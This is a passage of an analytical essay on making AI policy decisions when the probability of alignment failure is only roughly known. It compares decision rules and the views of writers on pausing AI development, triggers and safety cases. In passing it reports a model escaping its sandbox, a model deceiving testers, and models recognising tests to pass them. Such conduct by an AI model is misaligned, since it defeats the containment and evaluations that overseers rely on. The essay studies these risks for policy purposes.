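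Suppose the government regards anything above −5 as good enough. If it applies this threshold to actual outcomes, only halting passes in both cases, because conditional approval leads to −20 if alignment is hard. If it applies the threshold to expected values, conditional approval and halting both pass at every probability from 0.01 to 0.40, while proceeding passes only up to 0.136, about a third of the range. The government can then rule out proceeding but needs some other reason to choose between conditional approval and halting. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the threshold as a necessary condition and using other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among the options that meet it.

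The answer depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of −3, halting passes at more probabilities than conditional approval. At 1, halting never passes and conditional approval does best. At 7, only proceeding passes, and only at probabilities below about 0.027. A government that demanded such a good result would end up choosing the riskiest option. The rule is therefore most useful when people can agree on a level of harm they must avoid.

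Mogensen and Thorstad also ask what it means for an option to pass at "more" probabilities. Measuring the share of a range seems to require a weight for each part of it, and such weights may amount to a single credence. They suggest that defenders can avoid this problem if no member of the credal set is the correct one, since the weights then don't measure how likely each member is to be right. But writers on robust decision making often describe probabilities as unknown, which implies that one of them is correct. The reply also fails if the government looks at actual outcomes, because alignment is in fact either hard or not. The problem doesn't arise when an option passes at every probability in the range, as conditional approval does at −5, because the government then doesn't need to measure a share.

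The domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966, selects the option that is best over the largest share of the range, rather than one that is "good enough". Its weakness is that adding a similar option can change the choice. In the example, conditional approval is best over 57% of the range, halting over 36% and proceeding over 7%, so the rule selects conditional approval. Now suppose officials draft a second version of conditional approval with slightly stricter terms, worth 6.8 if alignment is not hard and −19 if it is. The original version is then best over 33% of the range, the stricter one over 25% and halting over 35%. The rule now selects halting, only because the two versions of conditional approval divide their share of the range.

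Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's criterion to an election in which each voter picks one candidate, and robust satisficing to approval voting, in which voters pick every candidate they find acceptable. With a fixed threshold of −5, both versions of conditional approval still pass everywhere. The comparison makes a good case against Starr's criterion, but they concede that other voting systems might be better still and don't need a threshold. There is also no record of success on long-term problems yet, because the consequences of those decisions haven't arrived.

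### Higher stakes and more confidence

Hill's own proposal assumes that people are more confident in some beliefs than in others. He represents this with a series of credal sets, each inside the next. The government might be fairly confident that p is between 0.05 and 0.20, and very confident only that it is between 0.01 and 0.40. The higher the stakes, the more confident the government must be in a belief before using it to decide. So it uses the narrow range for minor decisions and the wide one for major decisions. It can then apply the worst-case rule, maximality or another rule for ranges to the range it is using.

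Suppose the choice is about a small trial, and every value in the first table is divided by 1,000. This scaling would not change the decision of someone with a single credence, or of someone who always applies the worst-case rule to the same range. On Hill's proposal, the government would use the narrow range for the trial and grant conditional approval. For the full project, it would use the wide range and, under the worst-case rule, halt.

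The proposal also separates beliefs from values more clearly than the ordinary worst-case rule does. Experts can supply the series of ranges, and elected officials can decide how much confidence to demand for a given level of risk. Two governments with the same scientific advice could then make different decisions and say exactly where they differ.

The proposal's main weakness is that the evidence doesn't determine how much confidence a given stake requires, and the choice between conditional approval and halting may depend on that. The size of the stakes also depends on how people divide up their decisions. If officials split the project into a thousand small trials and judged each separately, they would approve every one, although they would halt the project if they judged it as a whole. Considering related trials together would avoid this, but officials would need another principle to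 decide which trials are related. Combining the proposal with maximality would also give the government the least guidance when the stakes are highest.

### How much depends on the invented numbers

Some of these results would hold under almost any change in the values. An option that is best at every probability in the range is best whichever one someone picks, and E-admissibility always allows whatever a person with a single credence from the range would choose. The specific verdicts depend more on the values. Raising the lower end of the range from 0.01 to 0.04 would rule out proceeding under both permissive rules, and lowering the upper end from 0.40 to 0.25 would rule out halting.

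The worst-case verdict also depends on the quality of the safety evidence. The −20 assumes that the developer would meet the standard in 20% of the cases in which alignment is hard. If that rate were below 10.5%, conditional approval would be better than halting across the whole range from 0.01 to 0.40, and a government using the worst-case rule would choose it. A stricter standard would probably also hold up more harmless projects. If developers met it only 50% of the time when alignment is not hard, instead of 70%, the rate in hard cases would have to be below 7.5% for conditional approval to be better across the range. Either way, the government could settle the choice between conditional approval and a halt by improving its tests, without learning more about how likely alignment is to be hard.

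## What each view advises on advanced AI

The government in the worked example knew what each option was worth. People who argue about real AI policy don't, and most start with the simpler question of what actions a poorly supported probability can justify. Their answers fall into five groups, and people in different groups can give opposite advice even when they have the same credence in alignment failure.

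### Acting on rough probabilities

After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry that they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked the agency's engineers and got estimates of about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 missions. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) points out that nobody had large statistical trials to draw on, yet the engineers who wanted to postpone the launch were right. His principle is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He adds that risk managers often have to extract contested numbers from experts' judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice.

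If the earlier precaution, which costs 5 units, would prevent 100,000 units of harm instead of 100, the critical value falls from 0.05 to 0.00005. Someone whose credence ranges from 0.02 to 0.60 and a sceptic whose credence is 0.001 should then both take the precaution. They only need to agree that the risk is above the critical value.

The *Challenger* comparison works better for precautions that sacrifice little than for those that sacrifice a lot. The engineers were asking NASA to wait for warmer weather, whereas a long halt to AI development might delay medical treatments by years. Price also suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. That limit seems too strict if AI would also make people safer. An AI system with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction would still be worth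 having, on safety grounds alone, if it lowered the chance of extinction from pandemics by 1 in 1,000.

The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a deliberately minimal argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He thinks people will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of this within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures, but does not specify which measures.

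One reader objected that superintelligence is far less than 1% likely in any given decade, that many organisations already work on AI safety, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of surprising progress than in an arbitrary one, and progress since then has strengthened his reply. The existing work on AI safety matters to a donor choosing among causes, but it doesn't show that a government is already doing enough. The third objection is too strong, because researchers have greatly reduced some alignment failures in existing models, though those results may not extend to superintelligence.

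A familiar worry about such reasoning is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave 0.12%. But the value of a particular action depends on how much it changes the probability. Someone who pays for one more month of safety research might reduce the risk by one in a billion, which is tiny even if the risk itself is 10%. Price's answer therefore works for a large government programme but less well for an individual donor.

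### Unknown odds as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen draws nearly the opposite lesson from ignorance. In a 2023 essay, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future people try to imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". He also warned that people who reason about the future from scratch become steadily more pessimistic, because disaster is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together.

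Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody would find their own ignorance reassuring. Alexander then tried to work out what Cowen's argument might be:

- Perhaps things that kill all of humanity are rare, so people should assume a low risk until they have strong evidence. But the rate depends on the comparison. About a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have killed nobody's whole species, while on Alexander's count the arrival of a more intelligent human species wiped out its predecessor about a dozen times out of a dozen.
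- Perhaps extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can change that figure by describing the other outcomes in more or less detail.
- Perhaps nobody should believe in a danger without proof. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

These replies show that we can't infer safety from ignorance. But Alexander goes too far when he says that someone totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50%. The aliens might kill everyone, trade with us or fly past. A person totally uncertain about all three would have to give each 50%, which adds up to 150%. His own 33% estimate for extinction from AI comes from long thought about the subject, not from this rule.

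Cowen also makes an argument that Alexander's starship example doesn't address. In the interview he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he said that worried people are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Someone can hold that view without thinking the risk is low. It is a claim about who has the burden of proof, and Cowen would need to defend it as one.

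### Restrictions and public reasons

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when some people would lose more than others. For example, a ban on releasing powerful models openly would require some companies and users to give up a real benefit because of a speculative danger. They put the burden of evidence on whoever wants the restriction. They also doubt that numbers help officials much. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

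Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a catastrophic risk, because wrongly dismissing one is the worse mistake. He notes that criminal courts make the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad. A restriction on AI isn't a prison sentence, but it also uses state power against people who may have done nothing wrong, so the same reasoning could put the burden on those who propose restrictions. Price's rule seems right for deciding what to investigate, but Narayanan and Kapoor's is more plausible for deciding what to forbid.

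Even there, their rule is incomplete, because a citizen who reasonably believes the risk is high can object to being exposed to it, just as a company can object to being restricted. A government can also give public reasons without stating a probability of extinction. For example, it could point to a model that deceived its testers, and people who disagree about much else could examine the test.

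Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They recommend these instead of restricting AI development. A reader replied that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The two tests are hard to pass together. In the worked example, none of the three options is best both when there is no chance that alignment is hard and when the chance is 0.40. Conditional approval fails the first test because it is worth 3 units less than letting the project proceed in the first case, and it fails the second because it is worth 3.8 units less than halting in the second case.

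Some measures are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Suppose protecting hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks is worth 1 unit if alignment is not hard and 5 if it is, whatever else the government does. The government should certainly protect them. But it can do so alongside any of the three options, so it still has to choose among them. If it insists that every measure be worthwhile at negligible risk, it is in effect making that choice as if the probability that alignment is hard were zero.

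Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out what this position recommends. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. They treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

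Resilience is a good investment for someone who can't say how hard alignment is, because it also helps against criminals and accidents. How much it helps in the worst cases depends on whether people get to recover. If an AI system could take permanent control at its first serious failure, as Growiec and Prettner fear, a well-protected power grid would make little difference. Kapoor and colleagues are testing a relevant premise by measuring whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If agents start to pass review, AI research could speed up with less help from people, and there would be less reason to count on slow human institutions to set the pace.

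### When precaution points both ways

Narayanan and Kapoor also believe restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The same reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that comparing two policies is sometimes easier than estimating the risk under either.

DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* lists the main considerations for and against a pause in AI development. A pause could let safety research catch up with capabilities and give governments time to prepare. But it could come too early, while the best models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for researchers to learn much from them. Chips and ideas could accumulate during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends. Careful developers might also obey the pause while reckless ones catch up.

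In a simple model with invented numbers, a pause halves the risk of catastrophe if it works and raises the risk by a quarter if it backfires. If *s* is the probability that it works, the pause multiplies the risk by

0.5*s* + 1.25(1 − *s*) = 1.25 − 0.75*s*

This is less than 1 when *s* is above one third. The original risk doesn't appear in the formula, so someone who starts at 2% and someone who starts at 40% should both favour the pause if *s* is 0.5 and both oppose it if *s* is 0.2, assuming they care only about reducing the risk. If they disagree about the pause, it is because they disagree about *s*, and settling their dispute about p(doom) wouldn't resolve it.

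Precaution doesn't settle whether to pause AI development either. Suppose the risk without a pause is 20%, and someone's credence that a pause would work ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. The risk with a pause then ranges from 14.5% to 22%. A person who wants to avoid the worst case should reject the pause, because 22% is higher than 20%, even though most people would call pausing the cautious choice.

The starting risk matters again when it is very high, because a backfire then can't make things much worse. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, a pause that backfires can add at most 5 percentage points, while one that works halves the risk, removing 47.5 points. That person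 should favour a pause if *s* is above about 0.1. The starting risk also matters to anyone who considers the other drawbacks of pausing, since halving a 40% risk is worth far more than halving a 2% risk.

Defenders of a halt often add that it is easier to undo than extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) compares the possible errors for a treaty against building superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to extinction. A country that wrongly signs loses the benefits of advanced AI and may fall behind countries that stay out, but it can withdraw later. This is a real advantage of a halt, but it is smaller than it looks if the country can't recover the lead it lost, or if the chips and ideas that accumulated during the halt make the next race more dangerous.

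### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think this kind of difficulty affects almost every attempt to improve the distant future. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two cases. In the first, an act such as stopping to help a stranger cross the road may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries from now, but nobody has more reason to expect good effects from stopping than from walking on, so people can ignore these effects. In the second, which she called complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons on each side and no evident way to weigh them. She thought imprecise credences might be appropriate in the second case.

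In a 2020 argument that DiGiovanni summarises, Andreas Mogensen compares a charity that distributes bednets against malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets save lives, which may increase population growth. That could strain resources, shrink wild animal populations, or speed up invention and economic growth, and each of these could affect the chance of human extinction. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour granting wishes. Under maximality, someone who cares impartially about all future welfare is then permitted to support either charity.

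DiGiovanni's pause example has the same structure. If signatures on an open letter calling for a pause rose from nearly 34,000 to 40,000, the increase would be too little evidence to settle whether a pause is more likely to help than to harm. Research may not settle it either. In the numbers above, a study that narrowed the credence that a pause would work from 0.2–0.7 to 0.25–0.65 would still leave one third inside the range. DiGiovanni mentions similar doubts about other safety work. For instance, public tests of AI capabilities might give companies a better training signal and so speed up the race.

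In later work, DiGiovanni argues that possibilities nobody has thought of make matters worse. A critic can reply that unknown effects are as likely to favour one action as another, like the matched coins in Joyce's bag, and so cancel out. DiGiovanni denies that people are entitled to assume this symmetry, because the possibilities they think of may be a biased sample of those that exist. The critic can accept this and still treat the bias as one more consideration to weigh, with a limited effect. DiGiovanni and the critic disagree mainly about whether that effect has a limit.

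Chappell treats the permissiveness as an objection, as do Thorstad and Mogensen. They think something is wrong with a theory of belief if it doesn't imply that bednets are better than wishes. DiGiovanni answers that maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary goals, since no reasonable probability function makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the pavement. He says the odd results appear only when someone tries to promote the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and he blames the ambition of that goal. He also thinks it is a mistake for people to change their beliefs because they dislike the advice that follows, and he suggests choosing among the remaining options on other moral grounds, such as duties not to harm people.

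That supports his beliefs better than his decision rule, since other rules for deciding with ranges of probabilities do give definite advice. It also suggests that cluelessness has limits. A government that wants to keep its present citizens alive for the next thirty years doesn't need to know how its choices affect the year 3000. Whether the pause would help is uncertain even over thirty years, because it could backfire in several ways within a few years. Keeping an untested model off the internet is less uncertain, and much closer to the example of using the pavement.

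### What each position needs to know

| Position | Probability it needs | Evidence that would change its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rough probabilities are enough | A lower limit above the critical value for the precaution | Reasons to put the risk below that value, or a much higher cost |
| Unknown odds are a reason to proceed | None, but it needs a separate defence of proceeding as the default | A detailed account of how disaster would happen that survives testing |
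| Costly restrictions need public justification | None for measures that help at any level of risk | Test results or incidents that sceptics also accept as signs of danger |
| Precaution, applied to a pause | The chance that a pause lowers the risk | Whether safety research catches up during slowdowns, and whether rivals do |
| Cluelessness | A set of probabilities | Anything that makes every member of the set favour the same option |

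None of the five needs a single exact probability. Someone who maximizes expected value needs one only if their range of probabilities includes the value at which the best choice changes.

### Planning for easy and hard alignment

Developers can also plan for several levels of difficulty at once, as Anthropic did in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023). If alignment is easy, the training methods of the time would nearly be enough, and the main dangers would be misuse and social disruption. At an intermediate level, disaster is possible but a large scientific effort could prevent it, and this is where Anthropic hoped to contribute most. If alignment is practically impossible, the company saw its job as gathering evidence of this and warning others, so that the world could stop development. It also said people should act as though they might be in the hardest case until they have sufficient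 evidence that they aren't.

A plan like this needs only rough probabilities. Suppose research on training methods gains 10 units at the intermediate level and nothing at the other levels, while better tests gain 3 units at every level. The tests are the better investment for anyone whose credence in the intermediate level is below 0.3, however they divide the rest between easy and impossible.

The levels are difficult to tell apart, since a model that recognises its tests may pass them even if alignment is very hard. Researchers would need another way to check what the model is doing, such as reading its internal workings, before they could relax. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put more weight on the pace of development. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called for companies and countries to cooperate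 in pacing AI development, with more outside observers. A slower pace would help mainly at the intermediate level, where extra time can produce a solution.

### Triggers and staged reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties decisions about a model to the capabilities it reaches. If a model reaches a "High" level of some dangerous capability, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires such safeguards even during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes other companies' similar commitments to halt development.

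A real case to which these rules apply arose in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

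OpenAI then added more checks. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Models train without internet access, and the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has also invited four outside groups to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains.

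People with credences as different as 0.02 and 0.60 can agree in advance on a trigger, such as stopping training if a model escapes. But they can still disagree about what "sufficiently" means, because somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI an internal group advises, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A trigger also helps only if the warning arrives before the harm. The August escape met that condition, which is some evidence for relying on triggers with models of that generation. An unnoticed escape would be strong evidence against doing so.

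### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Barrett and colleagues examine how confident a safety case can make people. They use Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers build the case for safety, search for "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a step in the argument), and record the doubts that remain.

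One tool in this method links the probability that a system has no faults to its reliability, and it can work without a full set of probabilities. For example, suppose engineers are at least 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, but have no idea how often it would fail if it had one. The system then completes 1,000 independent runs under the same conditions without failing. The chance that it also completes the next 1,000 is at least 97.4%, whatever the failure rate. The worst case is a fault that appears about once in 1,400 runs, which is rare enough to escape the test about half the time but common enough that it could well cause a failure in the next 1,000 runs.

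So the engineers need a lower limit on one probability and don't have to specify the other. But as the number of future runs grows, the guarantee falls towards the original 90%, which is far from Price's 1 in 10 million. It also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the test, and a model that recognises tests would violate that assumption.

Barrett and colleagues sort systems by how thoroughly people can check them. Engineers can test some systems thoroughly and others only in part. Others don't exist yet, but are similar enough to earlier systems that regulators can judge them by precedent and established theory. Superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so people can only review the quality of the reasoning about it.

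Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods can produce superintelligence, that it would be misaligned, that it would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be final. Barrett and colleagues add that even if this argument is sound, the case for a treaty also has to show that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that countries need it now. Someone arguing that superintelligence is safe would find it just as hard to dismiss every serious objection.

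One recommendation for systems that nobody can yet test is to make decisions that increase understanding, such as developing or deploying a system gradually. A government could approve a slightly more capable model, study it, and only then consider the next. This replaces a single judgment about alignment with a series of smaller ones, each supported by some evidence. It works as long as people can survive a failure at each step and learn from it. But when a system first becomes able to take control, people would have only the results from weaker systems, and would have to decide in advance whether those results still apply.
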